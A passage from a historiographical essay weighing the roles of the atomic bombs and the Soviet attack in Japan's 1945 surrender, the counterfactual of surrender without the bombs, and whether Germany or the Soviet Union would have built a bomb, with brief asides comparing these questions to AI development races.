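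Hasegawa points out that this was a recollection too, and that Japanese nouns do not distinguish singular from plural. Suzuki may have meant both bombs, in which case his statement doesn't place the change of mind before the Soviet attack. Hasegawa also asks what the officers had to gain by telling American interrogators that the Soviet Union had mattered more.

Japanese leaders had reasons to attribute the surrender to the bomb. Kido explained that military men could save face if they had lost to science rather than through their own mistakes, and Sakomizu called blaming the bomb "a clever pretext". Wilson adds that Americans also liked this explanation because it meant the United States had won the war by itself. Testimony that the bomb caused the surrender therefore deserves extra suspicion. But an officer could also protect his pride by blaming a treacherous Soviet attack, so testimony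 for the Soviet explanation isn't free of this problem either.

The effect of Nagasaki is harder to judge. Hasegawa thinks it changed nothing, and Japan's official military history found no record of anyone treating its effect as serious. Frank noticed that on the morning of 9 August Anami said Japan should not plan on the assumption that more atomic bombs would fall. That afternoon Anami told the cabinet that the United States might have more than a hundred, and that Tokyo could be next. Frank had thought Nagasaki's influence was only indirect, but this reversal led him to give it more weight. The timing suggests that Nagasaki changed what Anami believed, or at least what he was willing to say, although he went on arguing for the war.

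Neither the atomic bombs nor the Soviet attack made the army leaders propose surrender. Kawabe gave up only after he heard about Hirohito's decision, when he wrote, "Alas, everything is over." Anami said that Hirohito's personal appeal had persuaded him. In *Downfall*, Frank argued that the atomic bombs broke the senior officers' faith in Ketsu Go, since the United States would no longer need to invade. Hasegawa's *Racing the Enemy* later convinced Frank that Hirohito's intervention had done even more. That shifts the dispute to what persuaded Hirohito.

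### What the emperor said

Frank thinks the best evidence of Hirohito's reasons is what Hirohito himself said at the time. His statements point in different directions:

| Date | Audience | Did he mention the atomic bomb? | Did he mention the Soviet attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | Imperial conference | According to one diary | Not in any surviving record |
| 14 August | Senior military officers | Yes, as the enemy's "scientific power" | Yes |
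| 15 August | The Japanese public | Yes | No |
| 17 August | Soldiers and sailors | No | Yes |
| Soon after 2 September | His son, in a private letter | Only "science" in general | No |

The diary in the first row belonged to Masahiko Takeshita, who did not attend the conference. Hasegawa points out that Takeshita must have heard about the conference from Anami, his brother-in-law, and that nobody present recalled any mention of the bomb. Frank replies that the diary is reliable about other events of those days, and that the official military history accepted the entry. It's more likely that Takeshita or Anami added the remark than that everyone at the conference left it out. Frank has stronger evidence in Hirohito's criticism of the defences in front of Tokyo, where only the Americans could have landed.

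Hasegawa stresses the message to the troops on 17 August, in which Hirohito gave the Soviet attack as a reason to stop fighting and did not mention the bomb. But officials drafted it at about the same time as the public announcement, for a different audience. The commanders of the armies in China and South-East Asia, who had between a quarter and a third of Japan's soldiers, had replied that they would not obey the order to surrender. Frank argues that a Soviet invasion of the Asian mainland was much more likely to persuade them than a bomb dropped on a Japanese city.

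The public announcement was also an attempt to persuade, so we can't assume it gave Hirohito's real reason either. Public explanations of why a government or company is racing or holding back need the same caution. The private letter is better evidence because Hirohito had less need to persuade his son. In it he wrote that Japan was defeated because its military underestimated the British and Americans and neglected science. But why Japan lost the war is not quite the same question as why it surrendered that week.

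Hasegawa argues that Hirohito and his ministers said so little about the Soviet Union because they had trusted it to mediate, it had deceived them, and they did not want to admit their mistake. This is plausible, and Togo was certainly furious. But if both mentioning the Soviet attack and avoiding the subject count as signs of its importance, no statement could count against its importance.

Suzuki's reported words on 13 August are more useful evidence. When Anami asked him to delay, Suzuki answered that the Soviet Union would soon take Hokkaido as well as Manchuria and Korea, so Japan had to end the war "when we can deal with the United States". If he said this, fear of Soviet expansion helped determine when Japan surrendered and to whom. But the quotation comes from a popular history that gives no source for it, as Hasegawa acknowledges.

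People close to the emperor gave conflicting accounts of how the bomb affected him, so their testimony does not settle why Japan surrendered. Hasegawa cites Hirohito's aide-de-camp, who testified that the bomb did not seem to affect the emperor greatly because Tokyo still knew too little about Hiroshima. Asada replies that Togo and Kido were far more important men, and that both recorded the emperor's shock. They were better placed than the aide to know, but Kido also had more reason to shape the story.

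### How the two shocks worked together

Asada and Hasegawa both accept that the bomb and the Soviet attack had a cumulative effect. Kawabe told an interrogator in 1949 that the two events came so close together that he could not say which had been more decisive. Frank reports that Hasegawa counted twelve opinions from Japanese leaders on the question. The bomb ranked first in two, the Soviet attack ranked first in three, and seven cited both.

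The Japanese historian Kazutoshi Hando, whom Frank discusses, suggests that the Soviet attack ended the politicians' hope of a negotiated peace, while the atomic bombs ended the military's hope of a final battle. This explanation fits the peace party well but the army less well, since Umezu and Anami kept defending Ketsu Go after both bombs.

Frank divides the surrender into two steps. Someone with the authority to stop the war had to decide to do it, and then the armed forces had to obey. He thinks the bomb mattered more to Hirohito's decision, and that the Soviet attack was critical in getting the overseas armies to comply. He ranks the bomb first because the decision came first. But the decision alone would not have ended the war if the armies in Asia had kept fighting, so the order of the steps doesn't show which event mattered more to the outcome.

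The atomic bombs and the Soviet attack also gave the leaders an excuse to surrender. Yonai told Takagi on 12 August that they were "gifts from the gods", because Japan could now end the war without admitting that it feared unrest at home. Hirohito referred to the domestic situation at both imperial conferences. Frank believes that Hirohito's deepest fear was a revolt against the throne, and that the American blockade and bombing, including the atomic bombs, provoked this fear.

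The two shocks were also not independent. Hasegawa told Yamaguchi that Stalin was probably afraid Hiroshima would end the war before he could join it. Stalin learned that Japan had not yet surrendered when Sato asked on 7 August to see Molotov about mediation, and he brought the attack forward by 48 hours. If this account is right, at least the timing of the Soviet attack, and so some of its effect, was an indirect result of the bomb. A historian estimating when Japan would have surrendered without Hiroshima therefore can't assume that the Soviet Union would still have attacked on 9 August.

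### What the archives have settled

Hasegawa's research in Japanese, Soviet and American archives resolved some older disputes. Frank, who rejects much of his argument, agrees with him that Japan was not about to surrender before Hiroshima, and that a promise to keep the monarchy would not by itself have brought surrender. Both conclusions count against the early revisionists. The Soviet evidence also showed that mediation had never been a real possibility, because Stalin had already decided on war and was deliberately keeping Japan's hopes alive. He also planned to take Hokkaido, so Japanese leaders who feared further Soviet advances had good reason to.

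Historians still disagree about whether the atomic bombings or the Soviet attack mattered more. In his introduction to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-18* (2021), Mark Stoler called the bombings and the surrender one of the most controversial issues in American writing on the war. In the October 2023 update of *What role did the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Hasegawa still described the bomb's decisive role as a myth. But he had told Yamaguchi in 2019 that there was "no smoking gun" for either side, and that his own view that the Soviet attack mattered more was based on circumstantial evidence.

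He also said at the time that the Imperial Household Agency had not opened its records and that Anami's diary was still private. The diary might show why Anami changed his estimate of the number of American bombs on 9 August. A record of Kido's talk with the emperor that afternoon would be even more valuable. Hasegawa's account suggests they discussed the Soviet threat to the throne, while Asada's suggests they discussed the bomb. If they talked mainly about hunger and unrest at home, both historians would have to revise their explanations.

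## Whether Japan would have surrendered without the bombs

The argument over this question began with two claims that Americans published within a year and a half of the surrender. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) gave its directors' opinion that, without the bombs, Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and "in all probability" before 1 November. They thought American control of the air would have been enough by itself to force the surrender.

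In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) defended the bombings as a way to avoid invading Japan. He wrote that he had been told an invasion "might be expected to cost over a million casualties to American forces alone", with major fighting until late 1946 at the earliest.

The Survey's claim and Stimson's could both be true, because the Survey's is about how likely an invasion was and Stimson's is about how many casualties one would have caused. Critics of the bombings relied on the Survey and defenders relied on Stimson. Historians took decades to check either claim properly.

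### How the Survey's forecast held up

The Survey's staff gathered most of their evidence in Japan in about three months. They depended heavily on interviews because so many Japanese records had been burned. The directors wrote that the testimony of surviving Japanese leaders supported their forecast. In 1995 Robert Newman and Barton Bernstein separately compared the forecast with the interviews and found that most of the testimony did not support it.

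*How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?* (Gentile, 2001) reports that in November 1945 Paul Nitze, the Survey's vice-chairman and the main author of its summary report, asked Prince Konoe how long the war would have lasted without the atomic bomb. Konoe said that it would probably have gone on all that year, and when Nitze asked about 1 November, he said probably beyond that. He added that the army had dug caves in the mountains to fight from, but that the emperor would have stopped it before things went that far. His testimony suggests that Japan would have surrendered eventually, but later than the date the Survey called probable. The Survey left this testimony out of its published reports.

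The directors' own account of the surrender also gives the bomb some credit. They explain that the prime minister used the fear of more atomic attacks to bring the emperor into the discussion, which broke the deadlock. Hunger or more bombing might have broken it later, but the directors do not show why that would have happened by November.

Nitze recalled in his memoirs that he already believed in July 1945 that Japan would surrender without the bomb. AFPAAA's *Japan's Last Ditch Force* says that the whole study team had reached its conclusion before leaving for Japan, but Gentile's evidence is only about Nitze. President Truman gave the Survey access to decoded Japanese diplomatic messages in May 1946, but the forecast it published that July was almost word for word the one Nitze had drafted in March.

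Gentile found no sign that anyone on the Survey's staff objected to the forecast, although its air force and navy officers fought bitterly over other parts of the report. The forecast suited both services, since the air force could credit its firebombing for the victory and the navy could credit its blockade. The main objection came from outside the Survey. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in a June 1946 report that the bomb had "most certainly ended" the war, though he too had an interest in crediting his own program. None of these interests proves anyone wrong, but they help to explain how a poorly supported forecast got through months of review.

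Bernstein concluded that the Survey was "an unreliable guide" to when the war would have ended, and Hasegawa quotes this judgement and agrees with it. So even a historian who gives the bombs a secondary role rejects the best-known evidence that Japan would have surrendered without them. Rejecting the Survey doesn't show that Japan would have fought past November, but anyone who claims it would have surrendered by then needs better evidence.

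### Stimson's million casualties

According to History News Network, James Conant of Harvard, who had been closely involved in developing the bomb, commissioned Stimson's article to calm public doubts. McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it, and officials including Groves edited the draft. The article gives no source for Stimson's figure of a million.

Bernstein pointed to a much lower estimate, which military planners had prepared in June 1945 for a White House meeting on the invasion. They expected 193,500 American casualties, including 40,000 dead, if the United States took southern Kyushu and then the plain around Tokyo. At the meeting on 18 June, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, suggested that casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu would be no higher than in the capture of Luzon in the Philippines, where the United States had suffered about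 31,000.

"Casualties" includes the wounded and missing as well as the dead, which people often overlook when they repeat the figure of a million. In the planners' estimate, about one casualty in five was a death, so a million casualties would mean roughly 200,000 dead.

The historian D. M. Giangreco replied that the June paper was not the only official estimate. In 1944, planners had used the losses on the island of Saipan to estimate that half a million Americans might die defeating Japan. The June figures also soon became outdated. Bernstein (2023) notes in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History* that by early August a large build-up of Japanese troops on Kyushu had alarmed some officials in Washington, who considered landing somewhere else.

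Japan was also preparing thousands of suicide aircraft. The Survey's study of Japanese air power estimated that 5,000 suicide flights, at the success rate of earlier attacks, would have sunk about 80 ships and damaged about 900. Bernstein calculates that Japan would have had around ten times the fuel needed for 10,000 flights, although nobody knows how much of it could have reached the airfields.

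The estimates still differ enormously:

| Estimate | What it covers | Americans killed | All American casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners, June 1945 | Southern Kyushu and the Tokyo plain | 40,000 | 193,500 |
| Planners, June 1945 | The same, plus north-western Kyushu | 46,000 | 220,000 |
| Stimson, 1947 | The whole invasion | Not given | Over 1,000,000 |
| Frank, 1999 | An invasion | 33,000–39,000 | Not given |
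| Giangreco, 2009 | An invasion | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |

The last two rows come from the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Bibliography on the Debate over the Bomb*. Frank's figure is striking because he is a leading defender of the view that the bombs were decisive, yet his case evidently doesn't depend on a huge invasion toll.

Any of these casualty figures has to be multiplied by the chance that the invasion would have happened. Suppose there was a one in four chance of the war lasting until the November landings, and that the landings would have killed 40,000 Americans. The expected loss is then 10,000 lives. Someone who thought the invasion was certain would expect all 40,000 deaths from the same military estimate. So people who argue about casualties may actually disagree about whether Japan would have surrendered first.

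The Wilson Quarterly reports Walker's finding that Truman cared far less about the projected total than about ending the war as early as possible. Three days after Hiroshima, Truman said he had used the bomb to save "thousands and thousands" of young Americans.

### The alternatives

"Without the bombs" can mean that the United States never had an atomic bomb, or that Truman had one and chose not to use it, and the two cases lead to different histories. Hasegawa argues that having the bomb allowed Truman to issue the Potsdam Proclamation without Stalin's signature, because he needed Soviet help less. If the bomb had not existed, Truman would have had more reason to ask Stalin to sign, and Japan might have received a different ultimatum. Most of the dispute is about the case in which Truman had the bomb but did not use it.

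Hasegawa uses 1 November, the planned date of the invasion, to compare several scenarios. His judgements and those of other historians are as follows:

| Scenario | Would Japan have surrendered before 1 November? |
|---|---|
| No bombs and no Soviet attack | The Survey: in all probability. Bernstein and Hasegawa: the Survey's evidence doesn't support this. |
| Soviet attack, no bombs | Hasegawa: almost certainly. Bernstein: far more likely than not. Asada: possibly not. |
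| The two bombs, no Soviet attack | Hasegawa: most likely not, though he can't say what further bombs would have done. |
| Soviet attack, softer terms, continued bombing and blockade | Bernstein: probably. |

A Soviet attack is the easiest of these alternatives to imagine, because Stalin had already decided on it. Hiroshima made him bring it forward by only two days. Without the bombs, Soviet troops would probably still have invaded Manchuria by the middle of August, about eleven weeks before the planned American landing.

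Hasegawa expects that Soviet forces would have taken Manchuria, southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and perhaps Korea by early September. He thinks Japanese leaders would then have hurried to surrender to the United States before the Soviets could reach Hokkaido. Bernstein reached a similar conclusion, partly because American bombing and the blockade would have continued. Asada objects that Japan might have held out past November, but that is consistent with thinking it probably wouldn't have.

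American planners were less confident in June 1945, when they judged that Japan would surrender only if it faced both Soviet entry and an invasion, or the imminent threat of one. The main difficulty for Hasegawa is that the army leaders kept defending their plan for a final battle even after the Soviet attack. In his scenario, Hirohito therefore has to overrule them without the bomb as a reason or an excuse. He might well have done so, but no document shows that he would have. The result might have been worse for Japan in other ways, since Hasegawa thinks the United States might have accepted a divided Hokkaido.

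The opposite case, with the bombs but no Soviet attack, is harder to construct because it needs a reason for Stalin to stay out. Hasegawa thinks Japan would have kept waiting for Moscow's answer about mediation, even after Nagasaki. The United States could have dropped a third bomb after 19 August and a fourth in early September, and he admits he can't tell how many bombs it would have taken to make Japan surrender. Kido and Sakomizu both said after the war that Japan could have surrendered without the Soviet attack, but Kido told another interviewer that both the bombs and the attack were crucial. Participants know a good deal about why they made a decision, but they can only guess what they would have done in circumstances they never faced.

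Revisionists have often argued that a promise to keep the emperor would have been enough to make Japan surrender. Foreign Minister Togo told his ambassador in July that Japan would have to fight on as long as the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender, and Truman knew of the message. The promise was also a realistic option, since Stimson's draft of the Potsdam Proclamation would have allowed a constitutional monarchy. But even on 9 August, half of Japan's Supreme War Council demanded three further conditions, and it is hard to believe that the same men would have accepted the promise alone in July. Hasegawa thinks it would have strengthened the peace party without guaranteeing a surrender.

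Stalin's signature on the proclamation would have shown Japan that the Soviet Union was not going to mediate. Japan had put off answering because it still hoped for Soviet help. Hasegawa suggests that the signature and the promise together might have ended the war sooner, possibly before Hiroshima. He concedes that Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, would not have considered either step, though several senior officials favoured them. Stalin might also have been unwilling to sign, since a public ultimatum would have warned Japan that his troops were coming.

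The Survey had relied on the blockade and bombing alone. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Learning from Truman's Decision*, air raids had already killed more than 330,000 civilians since March, and the Japanese people were close to starvation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Bombers Defeated Japan* says the Survey's forecast assumed the bombing was about to become much heavier. The Survey's alternative to the atomic bombs was therefore not gentler.

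In 2023 the writer Edward Fuller argued that an oil shortage had effectively paralysed Japan's forces by August 1945. Bernstein checked the figures and found that how long the oil would have lasted depends on how quickly Japan was using it. Japan had about 2.84 million barrels at the start of July. At roughly 533,000 barrels a month, about 700,000 would have remained in November, but at a million a month, none would have.

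Bernstein's more basic objection is that economic data can't show when a government will surrender. Japan's leaders would have had to notice the shortage, agree on what it meant and decide that it mattered more than staying in power. The replaceability claim has a similar gap, because evidence that a rival could build a technology doesn't show that it intends to.

Fuller also suggested that the United States could have let in enough food to prevent mass starvation. Bernstein replied that this would have eased the pressure on the Japanese government, which was seeking peace partly because it feared unrest among hungry people. The blockade would then probably have taken longer to force a surrender.

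Finally, the United States could have demonstrated the bomb over an uninhabited place. Time's *Least Abhorrent Choice* reported that officials rejected the idea partly because the bomb might fail to explode, which they thought would badly damage their efforts to obtain a surrender. The scientists they consulted saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. A demonstration would probably have been even less convincing than the attack on Hiroshima, after which Japan's army still questioned whether the weapon was atomic.

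None of these steps looks reliable alone, but several together could have been much more effective. A Soviet attack would have removed the hope of mediation, a promise about the emperor would have made surrender less frightening, and the blockade and conventional bombing would have made waiting more damaging. Bernstein therefore considers it "highly probable, but not rigorously provable" that the combination would have ended the war before November. This is the best-supported argument that the bombs were unnecessary, although it still depends on Hirohito intervening.

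### The cost of waiting

A surrender in late October would have avoided the invasion, but it would have come eleven weeks later than the real one. People were dying throughout Asia, many of them civilians under Japanese occupation, and Bernstein cites estimates by Newman of about 100,000 deaths a week. At that rate, about 1.1 million people would have died during the delay, compared with an estimated 110,000 to 200,000 in the atomic bombings. Even a two-week delay would have meant as many deaths as the higher estimate for the two cities.

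This is a serious challenge to anyone who treats 1 November as the only date that matters. Frank, too, counts the deaths outside Japan against any delay. But the calculation assumes that the deaths would have stopped when Japan surrendered, and famine and disease usually continue after the fighting ends. If different terms in July could have brought peace sooner, the decision not to offer them also led to deaths. And the number of deaths doesn't settle whether it was right to kill civilians to prevent other deaths.

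### What changed historians' minds

In 1961 Herbert Feis accepted the Survey's forecast. As late as 1990, Walker wrote that scholars agreed the bomb had not been needed to avoid an invasion and end the war fairly soon. The most important change came from Japanese records that opened after Hirohito's death in 1989. Frank and Asada used them to show that Japan had not yet decided to surrender when Hiroshima was bombed.

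FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) divides the critics' case into separate beliefs, including that Japan's position was hopeless and that its leaders knew this and were trying to surrender. The new records greatly weakened the second belief but did not affect the first. Many people had taken proof that Japan was beaten to mean that it was about to surrender.

American documents did much less to settle the question. In July 1945 Truman wrote in his diary that Soviet entry would finish Japan, told his wife that the war would now end a year sooner, and predicted that Japan would "fold" before the Soviet Union came in. Historians could quote him in support of very different views. Even if his statements had been consistent, they would have shown only what he expected Japan to do.

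Bernstein makes the same point about the American commanders who later called the bombings unnecessary. He found no good evidence that any of the best known, including Admiral William Leahy and General Dwight Eisenhower, had objected before Hiroshima to using the bomb. Leahy had supported the invasion of Kyushu at the June meeting. Most of these officers also had reason to say that their own service could have won the war. Their opinions are weak evidence compared with evidence about the men who decided in Tokyo. For similar reasons, what an AI company's leaders believe about a rival is much weaker evidence than the rival's own plans.

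Public opinion changed too, but the reason is less clear. American Heritage's *Did We Really Need to Drop the Bomb?* reports that 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings in August 1945. Stars and Stripes' *Would Japan have surrendered without the atomic bombings?* reports that seventy years later, 56 percent of Americans called them justified, while 79 percent of Japanese people said they were not. The two American polls asked different questions, and neither shows that historians' findings changed people's minds.

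### What "necessary" meant

Some of the disagreement is about what "necessary" means. If it means that Japan would never have surrendered without the bombs, almost nobody believes they were necessary. Bernstein notes that no senior American official argued before Hiroshima that the bomb was essential to winning the war. If it means that only the bombs could have prevented an invasion, Bernstein and Walker think they were probably unnecessary, while many traditionalists disagree. If it means that the war would have lasted beyond mid-August without them, Walker thinks they were necessary, and Bernstein has argued that no available alternative would have worked as quickly.

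Bernstein can therefore call the bombings "very likely unnecessary" and Walker can call them necessary, although the two historians hardly disagree about what would have happened without them.

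## Whether another country would have built the atomic bomb

The United States had an atomic bomb ready in August 1945 largely because scientists had feared that Germany would get one first. Historians can now check that fear against German records. They can also ask whether the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if the United States had not. It did build one, but only after the Americans had shown that a bomb would work and Soviet spies had obtained the design.

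### Germany's decision in 1942

In September 1939 the German army recruited a group of physicists, the Uranium Club, to find out whether nuclear fission could produce a weapon. A bomb could use uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is extremely hard to separate from the rest. It could also use plutonium, a new element that forms in a nuclear reactor. By 1941 Werner Heisenberg, the group's most eminent member, had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but would take many years by either route, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016).

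In December 1941, as the invasion of the Soviet Union went wrong, Germany ordered a stop to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army soon gave up the uranium project, and a civilian research council took it over. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg what he would need to build a bomb. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists weren't serious, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Speer supported a small reactor project and started a huge programme to build the V-2 rocket.

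Most of the figures below come from *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). The number of German staff is an estimate that Holloway cites.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate | $2 billion |
| Staff | About 1,000 | About 125,000 at the peak |
| Uranium metal | About 14 tonnes produced during the whole war | About 100 tonnes in a single test reactor |
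| First self-sustaining reactor | None | December 1942 |

Germany could have paid for a larger effort. It spent two billion marks on the V-2, which Popp and colleagues think burdened its economy about as much as the Manhattan Project burdened the American one. But they conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, because separating the uranium took about two thirds of the American project's money and workers, and bombers would have destroyed any German plant of that size. They think Germany might barely have managed to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had started an all-out programme by mid-1940. Germany had just defeated France then and saw no need for a new weapon.

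The Uranium Club also never worked out how a bomb would function. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees trained in the same scientific tradition, worked it out in a few days in early 1940. Their memorandum gave the British government something to act on, and German officials never received an equivalent.

Szilard and Einstein were right that Germany had the scientists and some of the means to build an atomic bomb, but its leaders never intended to build one. By the time they seriously considered it, it was almost certainly too late to finish.

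### The recordings at Farm Hall

Historians still argue about why the German physicists didn't press for more. After Germany's defeat, Britain held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house, and secretly recorded them. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Mark Walker describes their reaction to the news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. Once the group accepted the news, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, did not believe this, and Erich Bagge later called it absurd. Heisenberg said that in 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 men.

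Bernstein and Cassidy call Weizsäcker's version a self-serving story. It still reached a wide audience in 1956 through a book by the journalist Robert Jungk, who had interviewed Weizsäcker and Heisenberg but had no access to the Farm Hall recordings. Jungk later acknowledged that he had been misled, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*.

The writer Thomas Powers later went further and argued that Heisenberg had killed the project. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued instead that Heisenberg would have built a bomb if he could. Rose's letter to Nature, *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* (1999), says Heisenberg had wrongly calculated that a bomb would need tons of uranium-235. Hans Bethe, who worked at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bombs, thought Heisenberg hadn't been working on a bomb. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes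 Bethe's view that Heisenberg lacked critical information he could have derived if he had tried.

Wellerstein (2016) writes in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen* that hardly any historians now accept the sabotage theory. He also doubts that ignorance explains the failure, since German army researchers estimated in 1942 that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of fissile material, which was about right. Gottstein, who knew Heisenberg from working at his institute after the war, also rejects sabotage and incompetence as explanations. He thinks Heisenberg was relieved that the cost spared him a moral choice.

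The recordings are good evidence of how little some of the scientists had thought about bombs, but poor evidence of their wartime motives, because the men had just learned that their rivals had beaten them to the bomb and that it had killed a great many people. For the replaceability claim, the timetable matters more than the scientists' motives. Even if Heisenberg had been keener, he would have needed factories that Germany did not have, and in 1942 he would have had to request them from a government that wanted weapons within a year or two.

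### What the Allies could have known

Nobody in Washington or London knew in 1942 what Speer had decided, but the Allies had some evidence. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Peierls studied the early ones for the British and concluded that Germany had "no crash program". In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, reported that papers from the previous six months contained little of importance. Popp and colleagues, who describe these reports, think the Americans probably never made a systematic study of their own.

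British intelligence may have had another clue that Germany's nuclear project was small. A Norwegian plant supplied Germany with heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account from Military History Now, says that by the summer of 1942 an informant at the plant had told the British that the shipments were going to only two addresses, one of them an academic institute. A large project would presumably have collected its heavy water in one place. The account also says that the British did not pass the information on.

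This evidence should have made a German bomb look less likely, but it couldn't rule one out. Around late 1941, Fuchs warned that a German paper on separating uranium might be a "blind". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, raised the same possibility about another paper. American journals had stopped publishing fission research in mid-1940 to keep it secret, so a careful enemy might have kept publishing to disguise its work. Even a perfect report on German work in 1942 could not have ruled out an expansion in 1943.

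Belfield is right that the Americans had good reason to start their bomb project, but that reason weakened as the project went on. Once they knew that a bomb had taken them several years and an enormous industry, they could infer that Germany, which was being heavily bombed and had no visible industry of that kind, was unlikely to be close to building one.

An American mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies to look for German nuclear work. In late 1944 its members reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. In April 1945 an American team found Heisenberg's last reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in the town of Haigerloch.

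### Joseph Rotblat leaves

The physicist Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project to prevent a German monopoly on the bomb. He explained why he left in a 1985 essay, which the nuclear museum excerpts in *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he heard General Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat stayed because he still feared that Germany might find a shortcut, as he explains in a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009). When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up on the bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

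As far as anyone knows, no other scientist left for this reason. Security officers forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his example could not have persuaded many of them. He had already asked some of them what they thought, and the most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

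The German threat had therefore been enough to start the project, which continued after that threat disappeared. By then the United States had spent most of the money, still had a war to win against Japan and, at least in Groves's mind, had a new rival. People who say they are building only because of a competitor may be sincere and still find other reasons to continue when the competitor drops out.

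Rotblat's departure also shows how little one person could change, since the Trinity test took place less than seven months later. Departures might have delayed the test, but only if many of those who had come because of Germany had been willing to leave together.

### The Soviet project before and after Hiroshima

The Soviet Union had a strong group of nuclear physicists before the war. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated, partly from a paper that Peierls had published openly, that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235. Then Germany invaded, and most of the work stopped.

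In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London obtained the report of the MAUD Committee, which the British government had set up to check the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and would take two or three years. According to Holloway, the Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the information was a trap.

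Stalin authorised a small research project in September 1942 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. It was still small in May 1945, when Kurchatov and Beria asked for 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Soviet leaders knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by then, but they felt no urgency even as the first American test approached, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

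On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed about 27 million Soviet citizens and ruined the western part of the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them searching for or mining uranium.

The Soviet Union's greatest difficulty was getting uranium. Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known supply, and in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough. Soviet scientists had found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany that spring, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in their occupation zone in eastern Germany.

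The evidence suggests that Stalin wanted some nuclear research in any case, and that the American bomb made it an emergency. If the Soviet Union had wanted a bomb just as badly without Hiroshima, it would have started looking for uranium earlier than it did.

### How much time the spies saved

The spies first told Soviet scientists that the British and Americans took the bomb seriously. Later they supplied technical information, much of it from Fuchs, who had moved to Los Alamos in 1944. He described the plutonium bomb in enough detail for the Soviet Union to copy it for its first test. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians have identified Oscar Seborer as a fourth Soviet spy inside the American project.

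Fuchs's warning about plutonium was particularly useful to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to test. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which can set off a bomb too early and waste most of its power. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, in which explosives compress the metal very quickly. Without the warning, the physicists might have discovered the problem only when they were nearly ready to build a bomb.

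The Americans revealed a good deal themselves. Days after bombing Nagasaki, they published the Smyth Report, an official history that explained broadly which methods had worked. Soviet translators studied it so closely that their version included a sentence about a reactor problem even though the Americans had cut that sentence from the second edition.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project are rough. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular article, says that historians put it at one or two years, but doesn't name any of the historians. Holloway told the museum that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though he thought it would have taken them longer.

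The production record provides a check on the estimate. Spying saved time only where a lack of knowledge was holding up the work, and many of the delays came from factories. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947, but technical problems shut down his first plutonium reactor for a year. The Soviet Union also had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. With enough highly enriched uranium, it could have built a simpler bomb that didn't need implosion, so ignorance of implosion alone would probably have delayed it by two or three years at most. The total delay without spying could have been longer, because the spies also helped with methods of production.

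Spying therefore explains part of the Soviet project's speed but not its existence. If spying saved two years, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1951 without it. That estimate still assumes that Hiroshima happened and that Stalin reacted as he did.

### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the War Department a report opposing a surprise attack on Japan. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how fear of a German bomb had faded by then and many scientists had begun to worry about a postwar arms race. Franck's group argued in the Franck Report that neither secrecy nor control of uranium would protect the American lead, and predicted that a race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They estimated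 that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the United States kept working hard.

Gordin collects several other forecasts from the time:

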